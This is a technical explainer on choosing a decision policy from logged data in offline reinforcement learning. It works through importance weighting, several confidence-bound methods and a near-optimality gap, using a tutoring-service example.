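# Choosing a policy from logged data with confidence bounds on its return, and limiting the candidates by divergence

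## What does it mean to choose a policy from logged data with a guarantee?

Choosing a policy from logged data means finding a good decision rule using only records of decisions made by another rule. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a hospital ward follows a policy when it sets insulin doses, as does a website when it picks a headline for a visitor. The learner receives a fixed batch of records, may not collect more, and must choose a new policy for use. Researchers call this field offline or batch reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to collect reward.

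The learner chooses a new policy before anyone has tried it, so it has only an estimate of the policy's quality, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Much of the theory is therefore about proving a guarantee, which is a statement about how good the chosen policy is that holds except with a small, stated probability. Such guarantees usually rely on confidence bounds, which are numbers that enclose a policy's true performance with high probability. They often also rely on a limit on how far the new policy may depart from the one that produced the data.

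Testing a new policy by running it can be unacceptable when it affects people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that an algorithm that learns by experimenting can do the most damage early on, when it has learned the least, and that accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, argue that freely exploring treatments would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify. Such trials are rare. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, three had run a prospective trial on humans and 45 relied on historical data alone. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, give cost and ethics as reasons for learning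 teaching policies from old records. Sometimes the policy simply can't be changed to run an experiment, for example because regulation or a contract fixes the treatment protocol that generates the data.

### A tutoring service with 10,000 logged decisions

An online tutoring service offers a hint, a worked example or a video when a student gets stuck. The student then attempts a similar exercise, and their score, between 0 and 1, is the reward. The service has done this once for each of 10,000 students. Each time, it recorded the information it had about the student, the help it gave, the probability it had assigned to that choice, and the score. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a contextual bandit, where the context is the information available before the decision.

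The behaviour policy, π₀, is the rule the service followed while collecting the log (many papers call it the "logging policy"). The return of a policy, J(π), is the expected total reward of following it. With one decision per student, J(π) is the average score there would be if π chose the help for everyone in the population the students come from. In a long course of treatment, the total includes many rewards, and each action also changes the situations that follow.

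The candidate set, Π, contains the policies the learner may choose from. It could be five rules that teachers wrote, or every policy that a given neural network can represent. A new policy's return must not fall below that of the baseline policy, which here is π₀, the rule already in use.

### What the log leaves out

A logged decision gives the outcome of only the action taken. If a student received a hint and scored 0.8, nobody knows what that student would have scored after a worked example. In ordinary supervised learning, such as training a program to recognise cats in photographs, a labelled photograph is enough to mark any program's answer right or wrong. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call logged data biased, because it over-represents the actions that the old policy favoured, and incomplete, because it contains no feedback on the actions not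 taken.

Suppose half the students are strong and half are struggling, and that after a worked example the strong students score 0.9 on average and the struggling ones 0.5. A policy that gives everyone a worked example then has a return of 0.7. But suppose the service that produced the log gave worked examples to struggling students with probability 0.8 and to strong ones with probability 0.2. Four out of five worked examples in the log then went to struggling students, so the average score after a worked example is 0.58. An analyst who used that average to estimate the policy's return would underestimate it by 0.12, and more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

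### Importance weighting

The standard repair is to count each logged reward more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the candidate would have taken the logged action. The importance weight is the probability of the logged action under the candidate, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

where x is the context and a the action. If the service chose a worked example with probability 0.2 and the candidate would choose it with probability 0.6, the weight is 3. Each logged worked example stands in for three, because the candidate would have produced three times as many.

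This example works through the whole calculation for a service that treats all students alike. The table gives the expected numbers for a log of 10,000 decisions.

| Help | Probability under π₀ | Probability under candidate | Weight | Times in log | Average score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Worked example | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 4,200 |
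| Video | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 3,000 | 0.4 | 400 |

The weighted total is 6,100, an average of 0.61 over 10,000 decisions. Computing the candidate's return directly gives the same figure: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.61. The behaviour policy's return is 0.51.

This agreement holds in general. In any context, the expected weighted reward under the behaviour policy is a sum over actions of π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × (average reward of a in x). The π₀(a | x) factors cancel, leaving the expected reward under π. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs π₀ might have produced equals J(π). The same weighting corrects the misleading 0.58. The log has about 4,000 worked examples given to struggling students, each with weight 1/0.8 = 1.25, and about 1,000 given to strong students, each with weight 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted total is 2,500 + 4,500 =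 7,000, and the estimate is 0.7.

This argument requires the probability with which each logged action was chosen, but not a theory of how students learn. That is why Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes the probability of the chosen action in every logged record. Girard and colleagues had to fit the probabilities to the tutoring logs afterwards, and an estimate that uses fitted probabilities is only as trustworthy as the fit.

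The cancellation also fails if π₀ never takes an action that the candidate might take. If the service had never shown a video, the last row of the table would be empty and the estimate would converge to 0.57 instead of 0.61, no matter how many students used the service. Swaminathan and Joachims note that such gaps can make good learning impossible even with unlimited data. Data with these gaps lacks coverage, which is how well the data represents the situations and actions that a given policy would encounter. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats coverage as the central difficulty of learning from fixed data.

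An unbiased estimate can still be wrong on the one log the learner has. A single worked example can add as much as 3 to the total, so a run of high scores by chance among those 2,000 students noticeably changes the estimate. If all scores are 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate in the table is about 0.01. The standard error can be many times larger for a candidate that mostly takes actions π₀ rarely took.

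### What a failure probability means

Confidence bounds quantify that uncertainty. A lower bound L(π) and an upper bound U(π) are given with a failure probability δ, so if δ is 0.05, then L(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ U(π) with probability at least 0.95.

The probability here is over the draw of the data. J(π) is an unknown but fixed number, even if the policy picks actions at random, because J(π) already averages over those choices. If the service started again with 10,000 other students from the same population and fresh random choices from π₀, the scores and bounds would differ, and the learner might choose a different policy. Over many such repetitions, J(π) would fall outside the bounds for at most about one log in twenty.

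Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, require an acceptable algorithm to produce bad results with probability at most δ. They treat the data as a random variable and the algorithm as a function from data to policy, so the returned policy is also random. The requirement therefore applies to the algorithm, and its designer has to meet it before any particular log arrives.

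If the learner computes 95% confidence bounds of, say, 0.58 and 0.64, it does not follow that the true return lies between them with 95% probability. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this inference the fundamental confidence fallacy and expose it with a deliberately silly procedure. The procedure takes two measurements of a continuous quantity and reports the interval containing all numbers if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It captures the true value half the time, as a 50% procedure should, but anyone who looks at the interval knows whether it has succeeded.

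Experts commit the fallacy too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. One study gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, but the review found similar misunderstandings across professions and levels of experience.

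Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call a policy safe if its return reaches a required level with confidence 1 − δ, and describe this as a statement about one's belief given the data, not about the policy itself. Morey and colleagues reject even the claim about belief. They follow Jerzy Neyman, who developed confidence intervals in the 1930s and recommended only that people act as if the interval were right, since doing so limits how often they are wrong in the long run. Neyman's reading is enough for a rule that limits how often an algorithm returns a bad policy. It is less reassuring to a hospital that will run the algorithm once, because the hospital learns that the method rarely fails, not that the policy it received is 95% likely to be good.

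Even the long-run rate holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, as Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. For the tutoring service, those assumptions include that the probabilities were recorded correctly and that future students will resemble past ones.

### No worse than a baseline, or close to the best

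A guarantee about a chosen policy can promise either of two things, and papers in the field do not always make the difference plain.

A baseline guarantee limits the risk of doing harm. The user sets a level ρ, and the chance that the algorithm returns a policy with a return below ρ is at most δ:

Pr( J(π̂) < ρ ) ≤ δ

where π̂ is the returned policy. The level is often the return of the policy already in use. That is the choice of Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, for whom a safe algorithm performs at least as well as the policy that collected the data. The algorithm of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh may also answer "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy can stay in place. An algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the guarantee perfectly and be useless, so the practical question is how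 much data it takes before improvements start to come through.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues tested such a guarantee in simulations of diabetes treatment. Their policies set the insulin dose before a meal, and the guarantee aimed to avoid an increase in dangerously low blood sugar relative to the initial treatment. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that caused such an increase, although its reward function penalised low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the algorithm with the guarantee never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. The patient was a detailed metabolic simulator, so the result is weak evidence about clinics, where the assumptions are harder to meet.

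A near-optimality guarantee instead limits what the learner leaves on the table. The chosen policy's shortfall from the best candidate is at most ε, except with probability δ:

Pr( max J(π) − J(π̂) > ε ) ≤ δ

with the maximum taken over the candidate set. The tolerance ε may be fixed in advance or computed from the log. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the name (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and measures the shortfall from the best policy of any kind. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) measures it from the best policy within a given class, which is the sense used here. The price of that choice is that a near-optimal pick from a poor candidate set is still poor.

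Near-optimality is a weaker requirement than identifying the single best candidate. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) studies the stricter goal and shows that the data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. If the top two candidates have returns of 0.610 and 0.609, telling them apart requires a very large log. A learner that only has to be within ε = 0.05 of the best return can choose either.

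Either promise can hold while the other fails. Suppose the tutoring service's baseline return is still 0.51 and ε is 0.05. If the best candidate has a return of 0.61 and the learner selects one with 0.53, the service improves on its old rule but falls 0.08 short of the best candidate, so only the baseline condition holds. If the best candidate has a return of only 0.52 and the learner selects one with 0.48, the shortfall of 0.04 is within the tolerance but students do worse than under the old rule, so only the near-optimality condition holds.

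If the baseline policy is one of the candidates, the best candidate is at least as good as the baseline, so a near-optimal choice can fall below the baseline by at most ε. Ruling out any loss takes a further argument, and *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) states improvement over the baseline as a theorem separate from its near-optimality result. On a hospital ward with a treatment that already works, the comparison with the baseline matters most. A new service with fifty candidate rules and nothing yet in use may have no baseline worth protecting, so the guarantee it needs is closeness to the best candidate.

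## How are bounds on a candidate's return computed from another policy's data?

Importance weighting estimates an untried policy's return, J(π), by averaging weighted rewards from the log. Each logged decision, with reward R and importance weight w, contributes a weighted reward X = wR. The average over all n decisions, X̄, is an unbiased estimate of J(π) if the log has no gaps in coverage. The lower bound L(π) is X̄ minus a margin for sampling error, and the upper bound U(π) is usually X̄ plus a margin. Methods differ in how they compute the margin and in what they assume.

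The candidate here is a single policy that the learner fixed before looking at the log. If the learner searched the same log for a promising candidate, the true error rates would be higher than those given below. For long sequences of decisions, some methods instead use value functions, which predict the future reward from each situation.

Suppose the tutoring service has 10,000 logged decisions and a candidate whose largest weight is 10. The second moment of the weights, d2 (their average square under π₀), is 4. The effective sample size, n/d2, is then 2,500, so the log is roughly as informative as 2,500 direct trials of the candidate. The failure probability δ is 0.05 for a single bound. For L(π) and U(π) to hold together with 95% probability, a learner can use 0.025 for each, which widens the margins a little.

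### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only the range of the data. If X always lies between 0 and b, the probability that X̄ exceeds J(π) by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

L(π) = X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With rewards between 0 and 1, b is the largest weight. The inequality assumes that the decisions are independent and that b is a true cap. It then holds for any number of samples and any distribution of rewards. Adding the same margin to X̄ gives an upper bound.

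In the example, the margin is 10 × √(2.996 / 20,000), or about 0.122. An estimate of 0.61 would give a lower bound of 0.49, which is too low to show that the candidate beats a baseline with a return of 0.51.

The margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, even if that weight almost never occurs. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example that uses 100,000 simulated attempts, of up to 20 steps each, to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The weight of an attempt is the product of the weights of its steps, so the largest possible weighted return was above a billion, although the largest observed was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a return that cannot be less than 0.

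### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance of the weighted rewards, σ²:

L(π) = X̄ − √( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) − b ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The cap b now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Because rewards are at most 1, σ² is at most d2, so a learner who knows d2 can use it in place of the variance. In the example, the two terms are 0.049 and 0.001, so the margin is 0.050. The lower bound rises from 0.49 to 0.56, and the candidate now beats the baseline. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would take about 60,000 decisions to get a margin this small.

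Bernstein's bound improves on Hoeffding's because Hoeffding's allows for a variance that the weighted rewards can't have. Hoeffding's margin equals the first term of Bernstein's with the variance set to 25, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 10. A variable with that variance is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its average is 5. The average of the weighted rewards is the candidate's return, which is at most 1.

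The learner usually doesn't know σ². Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality, from 2009, replaces it with the sample variance s² and pays for this with larger constants:

L(π) = X̄ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With a sample variance of 4, the margin is 0.063. Like the original, this version assumes independent decisions and a known cap, and holds for any number of samples. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, credit Swaminathan and Joachims with introducing this bound to learning from logged decisions. They note that Swaminathan and Joachims replaced the theoretical constant with a tuning parameter, partly because the bound may be too loose to use directly. A penalty tuned this way can still improve learning, but the resulting bound is no longer guaranteed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

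A very large cap is still a problem. If the largest weight in the example were 1,000 and d2 were still 4, the last term of the empirical version would be 0.86, making the bound useless. For the hill-climbing car, the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703.

### Truncating large weighted rewards

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh removed the dependence on the cap by replacing each weighted reward with Y = min(X, c), for some threshold c, and applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to the results. If every decision has the same threshold, the bound is

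L(π) = Ȳ − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s² are now the average and sample variance of the truncated values. Since Y is never larger than X, its expected value is never larger than J(π). Any number that is below the expected value of Y is therefore below J(π) too. The bound holds for any number of samples and needs only independent, non-negative weighted rewards. The decisions may even come from several behaviour policies.

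A small threshold discards reward, while a large one loosens the bound, as a large cap does. For the car, the best threshold was around 100, and truncation gave a lower bound of 0.154 when the estimate was 0.191. An older inequality by Anderson, which uses the whole sorted sample and does not depend on the cap either, gave 0.055. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it with one twentieth of the log and computed the bound from the rest.

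Many methods cap only the weight, but *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is optimal for its second-moment bound only if all rewards are 0 or 1. Otherwise, the learner should cap the product of the weight and the reward. With a cap of 10, a decision with weight 20 and reward 0.5 counts as 5 if the learner caps the weight and as 10 if it caps the product.

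Truncation does not give a valid upper bound. Suppose π₀ shows a video once in 1,000 decisions, the candidate shows a video in half of its decisions, and only videos earn a reward, which is always 1, so the candidate's return is 0.5. Each logged video has weight 500, and truncating the weights at 10 lowers the estimate's expected value from 0.5 to 0.01. An upper bound on that truncated value could be 0.02, far below the true return.

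The remedy is to bound the loss, 1 − R. The weights average 1 under π₀, so the weighted loss w(1 − R) has expected value 1 − J(π). The weighted loss is also non-negative, so truncating it gives a valid lower bound on 1 − J(π). Subtracting that bound from 1 gives a valid upper bound on J(π). In the video example, all the other logged decisions have a loss of 1 and a weight of about 0.5, so the upper bound is slightly above 0.5, as it should be. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) likewise controls the tails of weighted quantities to get valid upper and lower bounds.

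Bounding rewards and losses separately also keeps the bounds valid when π₀ never takes some action. The weighted rewards then omit whatever the candidate would earn from that action, which can only decrease the lower bound, and the weighted losses omit what it would lose, which can only increase the upper bound. In the earlier example of a service that never showed a video, the lower bound converges to 0.57 and the upper bound to 0.67, while the true return is 0.61. The difference of 0.10 between the bounds is the candidate's probability of showing a video, and more data from π₀ will not reduce it.

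### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t gives a much smaller margin by assuming that the average X̄ has a normal distribution:

L(π) = X̄ − t × s / √n

Here t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.645 for a large log. In the example the margin is 0.033, a third less than Bernstein's. The central limit theorem justifies the assumption as n grows, if the variance is finite. For any particular log the assumption is approximate, so the true error rate may be higher than δ.

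For weighted rewards, the approximation tends to make lower bounds fail less often than δ and upper bounds fail more often, because most of the values are small and a few are very large. A log that happens to contain too many large values has a high average and also a high sample variance, so the margin grows when the estimate is too high. A log with too few large values has a low average and a small margin, so the upper bound is more likely to fall below the true return. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) rejects Student's t, partly because the variance estimate from weighted data is itself uncertain, and uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only a finite second moment. Intervals that are valid only in the limit are still common. *PERRY* (2025), which combines logged data with synthetic trajectories, proves that its intervals reach the right coverage as the amount of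 data grows, and suggests Student's t as a correction for small samples.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the log itself. The learner draws n weighted rewards from the log with replacement, records their average, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The simplest lower bound is the 5th percentile of the 2,000 averages. The bias-corrected and accelerated version, BCa, instead uses the percentile

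Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − z) / (1 − a(z₀ − z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is its 1 − δ quantile, 1.645 in the example. The bias correction z₀ is zero if half of the resampled averages lie below X̄, and positive if more than half do. The acceleration a is the skewness of the weighted rewards divided by 6√n. If z₀ and a are both 0.05, the lower bound moves from the 5th percentile to about the 7.7th. BCa thus corrects for the excessive caution that skewed data causes in a lower bound.

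The BCa bound assumes that the resampled averages vary around X̄ much as X̄ varies around J(π). Like Student's t, it has the right error rate only as the amount of data goes to infinity, because resampling can't produce a large weighted reward that never appeared in the log. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* classes both methods as "semi-safe", meaning that they would be safe except that they rely on a false but reasonable assumption, though it notes that BCa is commonly used to analyse medical research.

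The same paper compares the bounds' error rates in a simulation. The simulation drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. Over 100,000 trials, it computed 95% lower bounds and counted how often they exceeded the true mean, which should happen at most 5% of the time. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The error rate of Student's t was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The error rate of BCa stayed close to 5% at every sample size.

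On the gamma distribution, BCa looks like the sensible choice, because a method that never fails when it may fail one time in twenty gives much looser bounds than necessary. But this result is weak evidence of how BCa would behave on data with more extreme values. The largest of 100,000 draws from the gamma distribution would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return for the hill-climbing car was more than 1,600 times the estimate.

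### Self-normalised weights

Ordinary importance weighting can give an estimate above 1, which is impossible for a return on this scale. Self-normalised weighting avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Ĵ(π) = Σ wR / Σ w

This estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and it usually varies less from one log to another. But it is biased. With only one logged decision, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is R, whose expected value is the return of π₀, not of the candidate. The bias shrinks as the log grows because the average weight approaches 1.

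Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a lower bound for this estimator that needs neither a cap on the weights nor truncation. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−x), for any x of at least 2,

J(π) ≥ B × (Ĵ(π) − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

with any negative value replaced by zero. The last term allows for luck in which students appear in the log. The margin ε allows for luck in which actions π₀ chose. The factor B, at most 1, corrects the bias and gets smaller as the candidate moves away from π₀. The learner computes ε and B by simulating new actions from π₀ for the logged students, which is possible because the weights do not depend on the rewards.

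The bound holds for finite samples, but its assumptions are restrictive. The learner must know π₀ exactly, and in each context exactly one action may earn a reward, as when a program guesses the label of a photograph. A tutoring service violates the second assumption, because a hint and a worked example can both help the same student. A rough calculation for the running example gives a total margin of about 0.14, wider than Hoeffding's. The method is useful when the largest weight is very large or unknown. Kuzborskij and colleagues found their bound tighter than its main competitors on synthetic and real datasets, and it improved on the earlier lower bound in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019), which also allows unbounded weights.

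Combining self-normalised weights with the bootstrap avoids these assumptions but gives up the finite-sample guarantee, and the resulting lower bound can be far above the true return. Suppose π₀ shows a video with probability 1 in 10,000 and a hint otherwise, while the candidate shows each half the time. Hints always score 0.9 and videos always score 0, so the candidate's return is 0.45. About 37% of logs with 10,000 decisions contain no videos. Every resample of such a log gives an estimate of 0.9, so the "95%" lower bound is also 0.9, twice the true return.

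The combination can also be too cautious in practice. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2021) trained policies for the hill-climbing car and computed bootstrap lower bounds from 280 fresh trajectories at each stage. Two of their three learning methods produced policies better than the one that collected the data. Bounds using self-normalised weighting never detected the improvement, but bounds that relied wholly or partly on a learned model of the environment did. The behaviour policy was unknown in these tests, so the weights were also estimates.

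### Logarithmic smoothing

Truncation treats a weighted reward just below the threshold as fully reliable and ignores everything above it. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues use a gradual version. Stated for rewards instead of the costs in their paper, the estimator is

Ĵ_λ(π) = (1/n) Σ (1/λ) ln(1 + λX)

where λ is a positive number that the learner fixes in advance. With λ = 0.01, a weighted reward of 1 counts as 0.995, one of 10 counts as 9.5, and one of 1,000 counts as 240. As λ approaches zero, the estimator becomes ordinary importance weighting.

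The lower bound has a short proof. Each factor 1 + λX has expected value 1 + λJ(π), so for independent decisions the product of all n factors has expected value (1 + λJ(π))ⁿ. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. Hence, except with probability δ, the product is at most (1 + λJ(π))ⁿ / δ. Taking logarithms, dividing by λn and using the fact that ln(1 + y) is at most y gives

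J(π) ≥ Ĵ_λ(π) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

The paper uses a slightly tighter bound, obtained by skipping the last simplification. The result holds for any number of samples and requires neither a cap on the weights nor an estimate of the variance. The weighted rewards must be independent, identically distributed and non-negative.

In the running example, λ = 1/√n = 0.01 makes the subtracted term 0.030. Smoothing also lowers the estimate, on average by at most λ × d2 / 2, or 0.020. The bound is therefore on average at most 0.050 below the true return. Bernstein's inequality gives the same figure, but using it requires knowing the cap and the variance.

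Sakhi and colleagues turned a classification dataset into a one-step decision problem and used it to compare the bounds. The table gives the gap between the guaranteed return and the true return, as a fraction of the true return. Implicit exploration is a related method that shrinks weights by adding a constant to the logging probability.

| Logged decisions | Self-normalised bound | Capped weights, empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
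|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

A gap of 1.000 means that the method guaranteed only a return of zero, which is uninformative. Implicit exploration already gave most of the improvement over the empirical Bernstein bound, but Sakhi and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as the implicit exploration bound for every candidate and every λ. Their bound was also the tightest overall across about 500 further scenarios built from 11 datasets.

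The formula gives only a lower bound on the return. The corresponding upper bound contains an average over the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Applying the method to the weighted losses w(1 − R) gives an upper bound the learner can compute, as it does for truncation. The method is harder to extend to estimators that add a model of the rewards to the weighting, because their terms can be negative, and the proof fails when they are.

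Companies often update a policy, collect data with it and update it again, so that each batch comes from a policy that depends on the earlier batches. The independence argument then breaks down. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, extend the bound to this case with an estimator that smooths the logging probability instead of the whole weight:

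Ĵ_λ(π) = (1/N) Σ (π(a | x) / λ) ln(1 + λR / π_j(a | x))

Here N is the total number of decisions so far and π_j is the policy that made each one. For a candidate fixed in advance, the margin is still ln(1/δ) divided by λN. The guarantee holds for all batches at once, so the learner can check the bound after every batch without increasing the failure probability.

Haddouche and Sakhi also remove a weakness of the original method, whose error term does not vanish even when the logging policy is already optimal. Their adjusted estimator bounds the difference between the candidate's return and the average return of the logging policies. If the candidate and the logging policy both choose the same action with certainty, the terms for that decision cancel. When the logging policies keep choosing the best actions often enough and those actions are clearly better than the rest, the learned policy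 approaches the best policy faster.

On CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the adjusted method raised the average reward from 0.508 to 0.558 when the policy was deployed 100 times, but only from 0.197 to 0.207 with a single batch. So most of the benefit comes from collecting new data with better policies, which a learner with a fixed log can't do.

### Betting against a proposed return

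The product in the proof of logarithmic smoothing is also the wealth of a gambler. To test whether the candidate's return could be as low as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it, for each logged decision, by

1 + ν(X / m − 1)

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If J(π) is m or less, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler ends with 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. The lower bound is the largest m at which the final wealth reaches 1/δ. Logarithmic smoothing is the special case ν = λm / (1 + λm).

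Other bets can give tighter bounds. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) averages the wealth over several bet sizes and offers the resulting lower bound as a replacement for an empirical Bernstein one, because betting bounds are often tighter when the weighted data are skewed. The paper keeps the Bernstein bound wherever its theorem requires a margin on both sides.

In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) adjust each bet to the wealth and variance so far and the number of observations left. Their interval is valid for any number of samples. For independent, identically distributed data, its width also approaches that of the interval from the central limit theorem, which earlier betting intervals did not achieve. With a large enough log, a learner can therefore get a margin close to the 0.033 of Student's t without assuming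 that the average is normal. How large the log must be depends on the data. The method requires values between 0 and 1, so the learner must first divide the weighted rewards by their cap. With a cap of 1,000, convergence may be slow.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) builds on the same kind of argument but gives intervals that allow unbounded weights, with no need for a cap. The intervals also allow logging policies that change over time, and they adapt to the variance in the data. They remain valid even if the learner looks at the results to decide when to stop collecting data.

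## How do lower and upper bounds combine into a guarantee of near-optimality?

The bounds described so far concern one candidate at a time. A learner who chooses among several candidates needs all their bounds to be right at once, because it can't know in advance which of them the choice will depend on. Suppose the candidate set is a list of K policies that the learner wrote down before looking at the log. (Very large sets, and sets that the learner builds from the log itself, raise further problems.)

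### Making all the bounds hold together

If each of 100 bounds fails with probability 0.05, an average of five fail per log. A learner that picks the policy with the highest lower bound is likely to pick one whose bound has failed, because a lower bound fails by being too high.

The usual remedy is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. K candidates have K lower bounds and K upper bounds. If each of these 2K bounds fails with probability at most δ/(2K), then

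Pr( at least one bound fails ) ≤ 2K × δ/(2K) = δ

so L(π) ≤ J(π) ≤ U(π) for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This argument does not require the bounds to be independent, so it holds even though they all come from the same log. If two candidates are nearly identical, their bounds tend to fail on the same logs, and the union bound counts those logs twice. The true failure probability is then below δ, and the intervals are wider than necessary.

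The margins widen slowly as candidates are added, because they depend on δ only through a logarithm. In the running example, Bernstein's inequality gave a margin of 0.050 for one candidate's lower bound. With upper bounds included, the margin is 0.065 for four candidates and 0.096 for a thousand.

### The guaranteed gap

The learner now chooses the candidate with the highest lower bound, π̂. This rule is called pessimism. The guaranteed gap is

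G = max( 0, max U(π) − L(π̂) )

where the inner maximum is over all candidates except π̂. The true shortfall of π̂ from the best candidate, π*, is at most G whenever the bounds hold. If π̂ is itself the best candidate, its shortfall is zero. Otherwise π* is one of the other candidates, so J(π*) is at most U(π*), which is at most the highest upper bound among them. Since J(π̂) is at least L(π̂), subtracting gives

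J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ G

The learner can compute G from the log, so it can report how much return it might lose by choosing π̂. If G is zero, no other candidate is better than π̂, except with probability δ.

The formula excludes π̂'s own upper bound because π̂ can't have a lower return than itself. Including it would make G at least as large as the width of π̂'s interval, even if every other candidate were clearly worse.

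The proof uses the lower bound of whichever candidate the learner picks, so all K lower bounds must hold. But it uses only one upper bound, that of π*, which is a fixed policy even though the learner doesn't know which one it is. A learner who needs only the guaranteed gap can therefore compute each upper bound with failure probability δ/2, however many candidates there are. With a thousand candidates, this reduces the upper margin in the example from 0.096 to 0.056, but the learner can no longer claim that all the upper bounds hold simultaneously.

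The same gap appears in research on identifying the best of several options by running trials. *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration* (2023) describes UGapE, a 2012 algorithm that recomputes the gap for every option in each round. A learner with a fixed log can't run more trials to reduce it.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose the tutoring service has four candidates, and that these intervals all hold together with probability 0.95. Candidate A is the behaviour policy.

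| Candidate | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The learner chooses C, which has the highest lower bound. That bound is 0.04 above the upper bound of A, the rule already in use, so C is better than A. The guarantee of near-optimality is much weaker. C's return could be as low as 0.58 and D's as high as 0.99, so C is only guaranteed to be within 0.41 of the best candidate. Without D, the guaranteed gap would be 0.05, because B's upper bound is 0.63.

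D's interval is eight times as wide as C's. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the effective sample size, so the log is equivalent to about 64 times as many direct trials of C as of D. The log is compatible with a true return for D of either 0.40 or 0.90. Choosing C loses at most 0.05 in return in the first case and at least 0.24 in the second.

The learner chooses the policy with the highest lower bound and uses the upper bounds to limit how far that policy's return can fall below the best candidate's. If better analysis reduced D's upper bound to 0.62, the learner would still choose C, but the bound on this gap would fall to 0.05. If the analysis instead raised D's lower bound to 0.60, the learner would switch to D.

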